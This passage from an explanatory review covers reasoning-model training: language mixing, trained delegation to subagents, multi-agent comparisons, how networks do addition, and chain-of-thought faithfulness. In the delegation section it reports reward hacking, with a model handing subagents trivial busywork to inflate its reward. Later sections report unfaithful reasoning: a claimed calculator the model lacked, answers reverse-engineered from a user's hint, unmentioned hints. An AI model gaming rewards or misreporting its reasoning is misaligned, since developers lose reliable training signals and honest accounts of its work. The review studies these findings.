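| QwQ-32B-Preview | Outcome rewards | 77.4 | 4.28 |
| QwQ-32B | Outcome rewards | 29.2 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Demonstrations and human feedback | 8.4 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Outcome rewards | 10.9 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Outcome rewards and a language reward, among others | 27.1 | 0.38 |

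Models trained on demonstrations and human feedback mixed languages least, which makes sense because people mostly write and prefer text in one language. But R1-Zero switched languages on fewer problems than R1, although only R1 had the language reward. The researchers suggest this may be because they always took the most likely next token instead of sampling. R1-Zero also wrote a larger share of its tokens in another language than R1 did, so the two measures rank these models differently. When the same problems were in English, each of these models switched languages on fewer than 1% of them.

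Some switches between Chinese and English have a practical use. The English word "undefined" takes QwQ-32B-Preview one token and is clearer than its Chinese equivalents, which take two. The model also switched completely to English when it was stuck, though it often still failed. Li, Xin and colleagues tested whether mixing helps by blocking English words on Chinese problems. Accuracy fell by 5.6 points, but the same restriction raised accuracy on fill-in problems from the Chinese university entrance exam. The drop is evidence that this model relies on mixing, but it doesn't establish that mixing is a better way to think, because a model that has learned to mix may do badly under any restriction it never trained with.

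The rewards themselves seem to increase mixing. When Li, Xin and colleagues followed checkpoints of a smaller model through training, mixing became more common, and mixed attempts tended to do better than others in the same group. GRPO would then give the mixed attempts higher weights, just as it favours a split that works more often.

Rewards are not the only cause of language mixing. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) examines s1, a model trained on English demonstrations. When asked questions in other languages, the model reasoned mostly in English but sometimes quoted a phrase from the question in the original language and then thought about it in English. The paper attributes this to a habit of quoting in the English demonstrations. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that mixing is most likely when the question is in neither English nor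 Chinese, and that the languages in a trace match those in the model's internal representations. It does not identify which stage of training produces the habit.

Those results support the view that pretraining limits how far a model's style can drift. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, the languages of most of the text its base model had learned from. The steering experiments also suggest that much of what outcome rewards teach can be built from behaviours that a base model has already learned, largely from human text.

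The training method only weakly holds the model to its starting point. GRPO includes a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model, but DeepSeek gave that penalty a weight of only 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, or about 25 times over R1-Zero's training. The penalty therefore limited how fast the model could change but didn't keep it close to the base model, so small drifts between replacements could add up to a large one. Terzolo and colleagues kept their reference fixed, which penalises the total distance from the starting model, though with the same small weight.

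## How models learn to hand parts of a task to other model instances

A model trained with outcome rewards can do all of its work in one text, or a developer can give it a tool for starting subagents. The model writes a subtask as an ordinary message, such as "Count the complaints in letters 1 to 40", and the harness starts a new instance with that message. The new instance usually has the same weights as the first but none of its other text. When it finishes, the harness copies its answer, but not its intermediate work, into the first instance's text.

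Handing work to a subagent helps because a model has a context window, a maximum amount of text it can take in, and its performance often declines well before it reaches that limit. A subagent that reads forty letters and returns "11" saves the first instance from reading thousands of tokens. The drawback, as with recursive decomposition, is that either the message to the subagent or its answer may leave out something the receiving instance needs.

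### Three ways to divide a pile of letters

Suppose a company wants to know how many letters in a 64,000-token file are complaints. Each model instance has an 8,000-token window and uses 4,000 of those tokens for letters. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) groups the usual ways of dividing such work into roughly three types.

- **Tree reduction.** The first instance gives each half of the file to a subagent, which halves its share again, until each piece is 4,000 tokens long. Sixteen instances read letters and 15 others only split the work and add up counts. The readers can all work at once.
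- **Sequential fold.** The first instance reads the first 4,000 tokens, then starts a second one with the count so far and the position to continue from. This takes only 16 instances, but they have to read one after another.
- **Free delegation.** The model decides as it goes. It might read a few letters, send one subagent through a batch of printed forms, and ask another about a doubtful case.

A tree works when the order of the letters doesn't matter. Wu and colleagues also used a tree to have GPT-3 summarise books. A fold is better if some letters contain only "the same problem again", because a reader needs the earlier letters to understand them.

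The first instance also has to work out what the readers should report. One of Sandlund's training questions asks how many sections of a document have more sentences with a proper name than without. Suppose a section is split between two readers, and the first finds 5 sentences with a name and 3 without, while the second finds 1 with and 6 without. If they reported only yes or no, the first would say yes and the second no. The whole section has 6 with and 9 without, so the right answer is no, but the first instance can work that out only if it asked for both counts.

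### Delegating without training

Sandlund gave several models a harness with just two tools, one for reading a stretch of a document and one for starting a copy of the model. The prompt included the length of the document and the size of the context window, and the models had to decide how to split the work.

GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B delegated only sporadically. Sometimes they tried to read the whole document even though it didn't fit, and sometimes they passed the original question unchanged to a subagent, which then faced the same problem. Claude Opus 4.6 divided the document into ranges, but it started so many subagents that it spent $300 on a 100-question test, and it still overcounted.

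Sandlund attributes this to pretraining, which teaches a model to continue text, and to later training on tool use, which doesn't teach it to split tasks. That seems plausible, because people write a lot about dividing work among colleagues but hardly ever about dividing it among copies of themselves that remember nothing. The finding may be going out of date, since Sandlund notes that OpenAI has more recently trained its models to work in groups.

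### Learning to split from demonstrations

Sandlund then trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on synthetic demonstrations, which newer Claude models had helped to generate. The demonstrations used trees where order didn't matter and folds where it did. They also covered items, such as letters, that cross the boundary between two instances' ranges. If a letter starts in an instance's range, that instance is responsible for it and keeps reading, 200 tokens at a time, until the letter ends.

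The table compares the trained model, limited to 8,000 tokens per instance, with GPT-5.4, which received each document whole. OOLONG-synth tasks require totals and comparisons over many small items, and RULER tasks mostly require finding or tracking things in long texts.

| Document length (tokens) | OOLONG-synth, GPT-5.4 | OOLONG-synth, trained model | RULER, GPT-5.4 | RULER, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
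| 10,000 | 0.718 | 0.606 | 0.954 | 0.949 |
| 20,000 | 0.666 | 0.540 | 0.938 | 0.949 |
| 40,000 | 0.600 | 0.535 | 0.954 | 0.929 |
| 80,000 | 0.539 | 0.561 | 0.954 | 0.885 |
| 160,000 | 0.556 | 0.464 | 0.929 | 0.868 |
| 320,000 | 0.479 | 0.470 | 0.954 | 0.858 |

Sandlund concludes that the small model matches GPT-5.4 on OOLONG-synth once documents exceed 40,000 tokens. It scored slightly higher at 80,000 tokens, clearly lower at 160,000 and about the same at 320,000. But each score comes from only 30 questions. If every answer were either right or wrong, a score near 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.09, as large as the biggest of these three gaps. The data are therefore compatible with a tie or a moderate lead for either model.

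More impressively, the trained model scored 0.47 on documents of 320,000 tokens after training on none longer than about 14,000, so the procedure it learned still worked on documents more than twenty times as long. But on RULER's task of finding the most common words in a text, its score fell from 1.00 at 10,000 tokens to 0.18 at 320,000, because it combined the readers' results in a way that lost information. For instance, if each reader returns only its own top words, a word that is fairly common everywhere can drop out.

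Sandlund also tried reinforcement learning after the demonstrations, with a language model judging the subagents' work. The results varied a lot between attempts, and the model settled on simpler strategies that lowered its overall performance. One likely reason is that GRPO compares each attempt with others at the same question, but subagents in different attempts get different subtasks, so it isn't clear what to compare each subagent with.

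### Rewarding every instance in the tree

Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, did get reinforcement learning to work. (They are a different group from the one behind the Countdown experiments.) Their models could start subagents, which could start subagents of their own, and every instance used the same weights. Each instance in the tree earned

reward = its own success + λ × share of its direct subagents that succeeded

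If λ is 0.4, an instance that solves its task while three of its four subagents succeed gets a reward of 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3. Solving the same task alone earns 1, so the bonus favours delegation even when the task doesn't need it. Gandhi and colleagues used the bonus in only one of their three domains, to get delegation started, and set λ to zero in the other two.

One experiment based the bonus on the number of successful subagents instead of the share that succeeded. Twenty trivial subtasks would then add 8 points to the reward, and the model learned to give subagents easy, unnecessary work. After about 40 training steps, its success rate collapsed. Using the share prevented this, although an instance could presumably still get the full bonus by delegating a single easy subtask.

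To get around the comparison problem, the researchers measured each instance's reward against the average reward of the first instances in the other attempts at the same original task. They also gave each level of the tree equal total weight so that the subagents couldn't dominate the update. In a batch with 8 first instances and 80 subagents, each first instance would get a weight of 5.5 and each subagent 0.55. In a crafting game where the model had to make items from other items, it solved 89% of test problems when trained with separate rewards for subagents and equal weight per level. It solved 75% without the equal weights, 79% when every subagent received the first instance's reward, and 61% with both changes.

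The next table compares models trained with and without subagents. Steps and times are averages over tasks that both versions solved or scored above zero on.

| Test | Score alone | Score with subagents | Steps, alone → with subagents | Seconds, alone → with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting game, 8,000-token window | 0.24 | 0.95 | 16 → 33 | 7.1 → 9.9 |
| Crafting game, ample window | 0.73 | 0.96 | 54 → 115 | 35.7 → 19.8 |
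| Questions about long transcripts (OOLONG-Real) | 0.203 | 0.320 | 7.1 → 61.5 | 12.6 → 175.4 |
| Web research (DeepDive) | 0.24 | 0.40 | 5.2 → 121.2 | 13.3 → 233.0 |

Delegation raised scores in every setting but took 2 to 23 times as many steps. It saved time only in the crafting game, where 84% of subagents ran in parallel. In web research, under 2% ran in parallel because each subtask depended on the one before.

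Some of these baselines were weak. On the transcripts, the model without subagents trained with a 32,000-token window on texts of at least 55,000 tokens, so it learned to search for keywords instead of reading them. It may have kept that habit in the test, where its window was 256,000 tokens. The web research test had only 50 questions, so the difference was 12 correct answers against 20.

The trained models adapted how they split the work to the task. On the transcripts, they nearly always used a single layer of subagents, each reading a chunk. In the crafting game, they used more layers for harder items, sometimes more than the six allowed in training. Before this training, the 4-billion-weight model in that game already solved a few tasks by delegating, so the rewards had something to reinforce, as with Qwen's habits in Countdown. This may partly explain why Gandhi and colleagues succeeded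 where Sandlund didn't, but the projects also differed in harness, tasks and computing budget, and nobody has run both methods on the same problem.

### Training only the coordinator

The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 to run what it calls an agent swarm. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Moonshot reports swarms of up to 100 subagents taking 1,500 coordinated steps. The coordinator learns to start subagents, and part of its training signal penalises work that only looks parallel. According to Gandhi and colleagues, the training updated only the coordinator, while the subagents ran on an older version of the model. Training could therefore teach the coordinator to write better requests but not teach the subagents to write better reports.

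*SwarmBench* (2026), which tests models as coordinators, found that Kimi K2.5 kept more subagents running at once than any other model tested. But its speedup, the time the work would take in sequence divided by the time it actually took, was no greater than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Subagents can cancel the benefit of running many at once if they wait for one another or repeat one another's work.

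*Uno-Orchestra* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter coordinator to decide whether to delegate. The coordinator either answers directly or writes a plan that assigns each subtask to one of nine commercial models with very different prices. A correct answer earns between 0.9 and 1, depending on what the workers cost, and a wrong one earns at most 0.1, so correctness always matters more than cost. But the training method rescales rewards within a group, as GRPO does, so when every attempt is correct, a small difference in cost can have as strong an effect as a length penalty. This should push the coordinator to stop splitting questions that it can settle with one cheap call.

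Before training, the coordinator averaged 48.1% across 13 benchmarks. Training it to imitate 61,201 solutions by a stronger model raised its average to 61.3%, and further training with rewards raised it to 77.0%. Cui and colleagues, who developed the coordinator, tested rival systems themselves. The best of these scored about 66% and cost about twelve times as much per question.

During training with rewards, the researchers hid the workers' names and shuffled their labels. When they left the names visible, accuracy rose by less than a point in each domain, but the cost per question rose from $0.16 to $0.82. The coordinator had apparently learned to rely on well-known names instead of finding out which workers a subtask needed.

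### Delegating through a program

Writing out requests one by one limits how many subagents a model can start. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) proposes a harness that stores a long text as a variable in a Python session. The model sees the text's length and a short opening passage, and writes code that searches the text, splits it and calls a model on the pieces. A few lines of code can start thousands of calls and add up the results without the coordinating model reading any of them.

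The table gives scores for GPT-5 in this harness, where it calls the smaller GPT-5-mini. With two or more layers, the subagents can also write programs and start further subagents.

| Task | GPT-5 alone | Program, no subagents | One layer | Up to three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a code repository | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| Finding answers in 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
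| Classifying and counting lines | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Comparing pairs of entries | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On the first two tasks, nearly all of the gain came from searching the text with code. Subagents mattered when the model had to judge the meaning of almost every line, which a keyword search can't do.

More layers of delegation didn't help every model. Qwen3-Coder's score on the counting task fell from 48.0 with one layer to 26.0 with two. Its programs often contained syntax errors, and with two layers its subagents wrote programs too, which created more chances for errors. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, independently reran the method with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 and also found that one layer helped on complex tasks but a second lowered accuracy. Any delegation lowered accuracy on simple search tasks. In one case, running time rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds.

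Choosing the split was also hard for a much stronger model. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% alone, 50.6% with the harness, and 65.6% when the prompt also contained hints about how to decompose the tasks. On the mathematics problems, the figures were 26.0%, 5.6% and 32.0%, so leaving the model to find its own split lowered its score there. Zhang and colleagues also found that worked examples in the prompt improved GPT-5's first split on the counting task, even when the examples came from an unrelated task. An 8-billion-weight model trained to imitate 1,000 successful runs by a larger model improved by a median of 28% on the four tasks in the table.

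### What developers report from practice

Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026), an article for its customers, recommended moving many subagents back into one main loop. In several companies' systems, a single agent that loaded instructions and tools as needed often did better than a set of specialized agents, and often cost less. One company had about a dozen subagents behind a single customer service agent and found it hard to keep their tone consistent. Anthropic still recommends subagents for parallel work, for verification, and for cases where a single agent's context has grown so long that the agent performs measurably worse.

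The same month, *The Thin Orchestrator* (Rath, Jindal and Verma, 2026) described a move in the other direction at Meta, from one agent to many. The engineers began with a single agent that had all the instructions for adding data columns to Meta's recommendation systems. The agent mixed up the instructions, applying one subsystem's naming rules to another, so they replaced it with 14 specialist subagents and a 1,300-line coordinator that does none of the specialist work. Another single-agent design succeeded 70% to 80% of the time when an engineer wrote a prompt for each job, and 10% to 20% of the time without one.

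Both are developers' accounts of their own systems, and neither is a controlled comparison. They conflict less than they seem to, because in both designs the model reads only the instructions it needs for the current step. Meta's account also contains little evidence about how models split tasks, because engineers fixed the order of the steps in ordinary code and a language model takes over only once a specialist has its assignment.

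### Comparisons at equal cost

A team of agents usually uses more tokens than a single agent, so a higher score may only reflect the extra computation. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave both sides the same number of thinking tokens. They also offer a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to win. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that the agents pass on. The messages are made from C, so they can't contain more information about the answer than C does:

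I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The inequality explains why the verdicts about sections were worse than the full tallies, but it compares solvers that make perfect use of whatever they read. An instance given all 64,000 tokens of letters has all the information and may still lose count. Tran and Kiela say that the guarantee no longer holds once a model uses its context badly.

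In tests of Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 models on questions that required a chain of facts, like the one about John Lennon's wife, the single agent was the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. The result is weaker evidence about tasks such as counting items in a very long file, where delegation should have its clearest advantage.

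Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, ran a preregistered test comparing a single agent with a team of agents in simulated customer service. The team had a coordinator that talked to the customer, a database agent and a policy adviser, all running on the same model. The whole team shared a fixed token limit based on the single agent's token use. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and service domain that met the basic validity checks, and tied in the other. Over the main set of 12 combinations, it scored 28 percentage points lower on average. With no token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

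The researchers caused one of these failures themselves. The coordinator never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of the coordinator's orders for changes exactly as written. Yang and Shi disclose this and built a fix, but they didn't rerun the full experiment. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against this particular team of agents, but weaker evidence against teams in general.

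Yang and Shi were testing a rule from Kim and colleagues, who had compared 260 setups and concluded that teams help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time. In the two combinations below that threshold, the team of agents scored 13 and 22 points lower than the single agent. But these models had no training in delegation, and people had designed the team. The natural next test would be to run the models that Gandhi and colleagues trained, with and without subagents, on the same number of tokens.

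### Human offices and token limits

The fixed roles in these systems come from human organisations. Anthropic describes companies that gave each team its own subagent, so the design reproduced the org chart. People benefit from specialising partly because expertise takes years to acquire. But a "policy adviser" and a "database agent" running on the same model have the same weights and differ only in their instructions and tools. Specialising can still keep irrelevant text out of each agent's context window, but so can loading instructions only when they are needed.

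*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, suggests that AI systems borrow several ideas from the study of organisations. One is span of control, the number of workers a manager can supervise well. A coordinator that reads its subagents' reports has a similar limit. If it has an 8,000-token window, with 3,000 tokens of instructions and reports of 100 tokens each, it can read at most 50 reports. But in the Python harness, a program can add up thousands of reports without the coordinator reading them, so the limit doesn't apply to those reports.

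In the principal-agent problem, someone who receives a task follows their own interests instead of the principal's. Rewarding a model for the number of subagents it used produced a similar problem, except that the delegating instance was the one exploiting the developer's reward. It handed out unnecessary work, much as a manager might if the firm paid them per hire.

The tree of halves has a simpler origin, which is the limited size of the context window. A document of 64,000 tokens needs 16 readers if each can read 4,000 tokens, even if no office ever divided work that way. Delegation can also save money. In Yang and Shi's pilot, the single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote, because a model rereads its history at each step. An agent that takes 100 steps and adds 1,000 tokens at each reads about 5 million tokens. Ten subagents taking 10 steps each would read about 550,000, plus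 whatever the coordinator reads. The saving shrinks if the subagents have to reread the same background, or if the provider charges less for text that the model has already processed.

Economists describe a related choice in firms, which weigh doing a job themselves against the cost of arranging for someone else to do it. Tomašev and colleagues apply this idea to agents, and the cost term in Cui and colleagues' reward captures part of the tradeoff. How trained models make this choice seems to depend more on the task than on how people divide work in an office. In the crafting game, Gandhi and colleagues' model built deeper trees for deeper recipes, and a person with the same recipes and a few helpers might have drawn the same trees.

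## What human practice can and cannot reveal about a model's method

Gandhi and colleagues' model split crafting recipes much as a person with a few helpers might have. A match like that makes it easy to infer that a model solves a problem by the same steps people use. For the baker problem, those steps would be finding 48, then 18, then 9.

People who infer a model's method from human practice rely on one or more of three facts. Models learn from text that people wrote. Tasks have a structure of their own that constrains any solver. And useful ways of dividing a task tend to recur, so solvers with little else in common may still choose the same ones.

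### Three reasons to expect a human method

Pretraining text includes pages that explain how to add by carrying, and many more that contain only sums and their totals. The explanations train a model to write explanations, while the bare totals train it to put 95 after "36 + 59 =" by whatever computation its weights can implement. The training loss doesn't require that computation to match the written explanation. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of its research on Claude, reports more generally that models learn their own strategies during training and that developers can't simply read those strategies from the model. Human text is therefore good evidence about the steps a model will write, and weaker evidence about what it does in a forward pass. Even the written steps can become less like human writing once a developer trains with outcome rewards.

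Any solver that always gets the baker problem right must use the number of trays, the rolls per tray and the number sold, because changing any of them changes the answer. But it can avoid calculating 48 by halving both numbers first. *A starting point for making sense of task structure (in machine learning)*, an essay on how to find out which tasks a network treats as related, distinguishes the way a task divides from the way a particular system divides it. Knowing one helps in guessing the other. The essay also warns that people's categories may cut across the model's, and calls this plausibly the default. If very different solvers divided a task the same way, that would be some evidence that the division belongs to the task.

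Whether different solvers break a task down the same way depends on what limits them. In Correa and colleagues' framework, the best subgoals changed with the search algorithm even when the task stayed the same. Someone adding long numbers on paper can attend to only a column or so at a time and writes down the carry. A network can do thousands of small calculations in parallel in one layer, but it has only a few dozen layers. In schoolbook addition, each column depends on the carry from the one to its right, so the method suits the person but leaves most of the network's parallel capacity unused.

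Inferring a model's method from human practice still works in some cases. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a short medical case and had it choose one further symptom to ask about. The patient was 30 weeks pregnant and had abdominal pain, a headache, high blood pressure and raised liver enzymes. A doctor would suspect preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and ask about a symptom that would confirm it. The model asked about disturbed vision, and its features for preeclampsia were active although the word wasn't in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed those features, it asked instead about loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder disorder, the other diagnosis it had represented. The intervention confirmed that the model, like a doctor, used the diagnosis as an intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues add that other medical examples were messier, with many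 rules of thumb contributing at once.

### Same answers, different procedures

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, argued in his 1982 book *Vision* that an information-processing system needs explaining at three levels.

| Level | Question | Baker problem |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does the solver work out, and why? | Half of the rolls left after the sale |
| Algorithmic | How does it represent the quantities, and by what steps does it proceed? | 48, 18, 9, or else 24 and 15, then 9 |
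| Implementational | What physically carries out the steps? | A brain with a pencil, or a network's weights on a chip |

Correct answers, however many, are evidence only about the computational level. Both procedures in the middle row compute the same function, so counting correct answers cannot distinguish them.

The two procedures do differ in their intermediate results. If the baker sells 31 rolls, the first produces whole numbers until the last step, 17 ÷ 2 = 8.5, while the second produces a fraction straight away, at 31 ÷ 2 = 15.5. Solvers who are bad at fractions would therefore go wrong at different points depending on which procedure they used, and those who stopped halfway would have different numbers written down. A claim about a model's algorithm has to rest on this kind of evidence, such as errors and intermediate results.

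### How models add

Addition is the best test case because nearly everyone learns the same method at school and researchers have examined the internal computations of several models during addition.

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "36+59=" and found two parallel paths. On one, features for numbers of about the right size led to a feature for sums near 92. On the other, a feature that works like an entry in the one-digit addition table (a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9) led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two sum features produced 95.

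Such a method needs no carry. Suppose the network estimates the sum as 92 and picks the closest number ending in 5, which is 95. The method gives the right answer whenever the estimate is within 4 of the true sum.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The attribution graph for this longer conversation showed the same features as before and no sign of that procedure. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations, and learned to add in some other way. Its method does share one part with the schoolbook method, a memorised table of one-digit sums.

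Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three open models with 6 to 8 billion weights: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. On sums of two numbers below 100, these were right 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time. All three represented a number as a position on several dials at once, with 2, 5, 10 and 100 marks, together with a straight line along which larger numbers lie further out. On a dial with T marks, the number *a* sits at the point

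( cos(2πa ÷ T), sin(2πa ÷ T) )

Adding *b* means turning the hand forward *b* marks, like working out what a clock will show in nine hours. The dials for 36 + 59 read as follows.

| Marks on the dial | 36 | 59 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The marks on the largest dial are only 3.6 degrees apart, against 36 degrees on the dial of ten, so a small disturbance can shift the large dial by several units without changing the last digit, which the network reads from the dial of ten. The largest dial would be enough if the network could read it perfectly. Kantamneni and Tegmark conjecture that networks use the dials for accuracy, much as people use decimal digits rather than a slide rule.

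To check that the networks use this representation, the researchers took a problem such as *a* + *b*, changed *a* to another number, and then restored only the part of the original activations that the dials and the line describe. In GPT-J this raised the score of the original answer by up to 7.21 points, compared with 8.34 for restoring the activations in full and 6.13 for a standard statistical summary of the same size. They also found that, roughly, attention in GPT-J's layers 9 to 14 brings the two numbers to the last token, feed-forward blocks 14 to 18 build the position of the sum, and blocks 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. They couldn't find out exactly how the middle blocks combine the two positions.

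In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a conclusion that sounds quite different. They found that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", something between a general algorithm and a memorised list of sums. They studied individual neurons in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough for nearly all of its arithmetic. Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern, such as even numbers or numbers within some interval. One became active on subtractions whose result lay between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68, and made answers in that range more likely. Each neuron narrows the answer a little, and enough of them together pick out the right one.

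Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems that the rule covered by 29 points on average, from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. Accuracy fell only partway because the remaining rules still favoured the right answer. The researchers also followed Pythia-6.9B through training and found no sign that it had used a different method earlier. They defined the neuron types by looking at activation patterns and naming the ones they recognised, which they acknowledge as a source of human bias.

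### Whether the accounts agree

Two of the three accounts, Kantamneni and Tegmark's and Nikankin and colleagues', cover some of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. The accounts differ partly in how they describe the neurons. In Nikankin and colleagues' account, a neuron that responds when a sum ends in 5 is one rule among many, while in Kantamneni and Tegmark's it responds to one position on the dial of ten. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) searched the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the kinds of features that Anthropic had found in Claude. It found both ones-digit and tens-digit features, and noted that Nikankin and colleagues had already seen the same ones.

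Researchers still disagree about how much the dials explain. Nikankin and colleagues consider dial-like features a partial view of a larger collection of rules. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that turning dials may be one of several methods working together, and their reconstruction explained less of Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour than of the other two models'. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), an overview of such findings, argues that a single label for a mechanism can hide "an interacting plurality", which seems the fairest summary so far of how models add.

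None of the three accounts reports a carry passing from column to column. But all three covered short sums, and the open models read each number as a single token, so they had no columns to work through. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models that read digits one at a time might work differently, and there is now an example. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer trained on multiplication with a space before each digit of the answer. The network learned to represent the carry explicitly, at the position of the space. Transformers can therefore learn something close to the schoolbook method, given suitable training data and format, but the fact that people carry doesn't tell us which models do.

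### Do written steps report the method?

Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 after it had already answered, so the description could not have helped it. A chain of thought comes before the answer and might. Lindsey and colleagues compared three chains from the same model:

- For the square root of 0.64, the graph showed the model working out the root of 64, as the text said.
- One problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, though it didn't have one, and the graph showed no sign of any real calculation.
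- In a version of that problem where the result had to be multiplied by 5, the user claimed to have got about 4. The model divided 4 by 5 and then presented 0.8 as the cosine it had found.

In the last case, the text sets out a sensible split (find the cosine, then multiply), but the network worked through it in reverse. The researchers confirmed this by changing the number the user suggested. The chain changed to reach the new number, whereas on the square root the model reached 8 whatever the user suggested.

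Earlier experiments had found similar gaps without looking inside the network. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct option was always (A). The models leaned towards (A) on a new question and wrote plausible reasons that didn't mention the pattern. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tested newer reasoning models by adding hints about the answer to the prompt. The models often used a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning.

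These experiments show that a trace can leave out something that influenced the answer, but they are weaker evidence about how the model decomposed the problem. A model given a hint that the answer is 9 might write 48, 18 and 9 without mentioning the hint, and a researcher would still not know whether the model needed the 48.

Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested that more directly in 2023 by cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes and checking whether the answer changed. How much the answer depended on the text varied a lot from task to task. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the cutting method to current open models. They ended the reasoning after each sentence of a trace and made the model answer at once. This gives a series of answers, starting with the one the model would give with no reasoning.

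On Qwen3-4B, averaged over four kinds of task, the answer changed on only 32% of questions. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. How often the answer changed differed greatly between tasks. The table shows how often it never changed, before any smoothing of brief flips. The last column gives the range over four Qwen3 models and two settings of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

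| Task | Qwen3-4B, answer never changed (%) | All models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 97.7 | 87–99 |
| Multiple choice | 58.6 | 50–68 |
| Writing a search query | 53.5 | 54–88 |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 19.4 | 8–31 |

Choosing a tool from a short list requires little reasoning, and the models had usually chosen before they wrote anything. Qwen3-4B changed its answer at least once on about four in five of the mathematics problems.

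That pattern supports a common reply to doubts about written reasoning, which is that the steps matter when a task is too hard for a single pass. A model that can already answer doesn't need the text, which could then contain anything, but a model that can't has to use the text to hold intermediate results, as it does for the shuffled cups. The cosine problem shows that the model must also be able to do each step. Claude 3.5 Haiku couldn't find the cosine with or without text, so it made one up. Even a model that needs its text may not use each step as written. In Dziri and colleagues' multiplication experiments, most of the correct products came after at least one wrong step.

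Datta and colleagues regard much of the reasoning after the answer last changes as unnecessary, since stopping early saved Qwen3-4B about 500 tokens per question and lowered its accuracy by less than 2 points. But nobody can know at the time that a change will be the last, and the researchers call the figure an upper bound on what an ideal stopping rule could save. Their method also can't detect decomposition within the forward pass. If the answer never changes, the network may have worked out every subproblem before it wrote a word, as the small network that Ye and colleagues studied seemed to do.

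### Answering each part separately

A developer can also make a model's written decomposition affect its answer by controlling what the model sees. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) had models break a question into subquestions, answer these in separate contexts and then combine the answers. This greatly improved several measures of faithfulness over ordinary chain of thought, while keeping some of chain of thought's gain in accuracy.

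The baker problem shows why. Suppose the prompt includes a hint that the answer is 12. In one continuous chain, the model can adjust every step to reach 12. A separate instance given only "How many rolls are there in 4 trays of 12?" computes 48 without the hint's influence, and the final step has to use that result.

The guarantee has limits. The instance that writes the subquestions has seen the hint and could pass it on through their phrasing, as the model in Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment passed on nationality through its tone. The method also shows only that the answer depends on the parts, not how the network computes each part. The instance that multiplies 4 by 12 could still use a method found in no schoolbook.

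### People's reports have gaps too

Psychologists have long known that people, too, explain their own behaviour badly, even though a person who talks aloud seems to have the advantage of describing their own thinking. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared several identical pairs of stockings. About 40% chose the pair on the far right, almost four times as many as chose the pair on the far left, but no shopper named its position as a reason. These shoppers closely resemble the models that leaned towards option (A).

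Reports like these can be wrong about causes and still contain useful information. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 people who talked aloud while each making 19 choices between pairs of gambles. A language model wrote small programs to predict each person's choices, using either their earlier choices alone or those choices plus what they had said. The researchers then scored the best program for each person on 10 choices the language model had not seen.

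Programs based on both kinds of data predicted better on average, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. They were better for 59.7% of participants. Adding the transcripts also changed which family the best program belonged to for 69.4% of participants, often from programs that compare the options directly to programs that first work out an overall value for each option.

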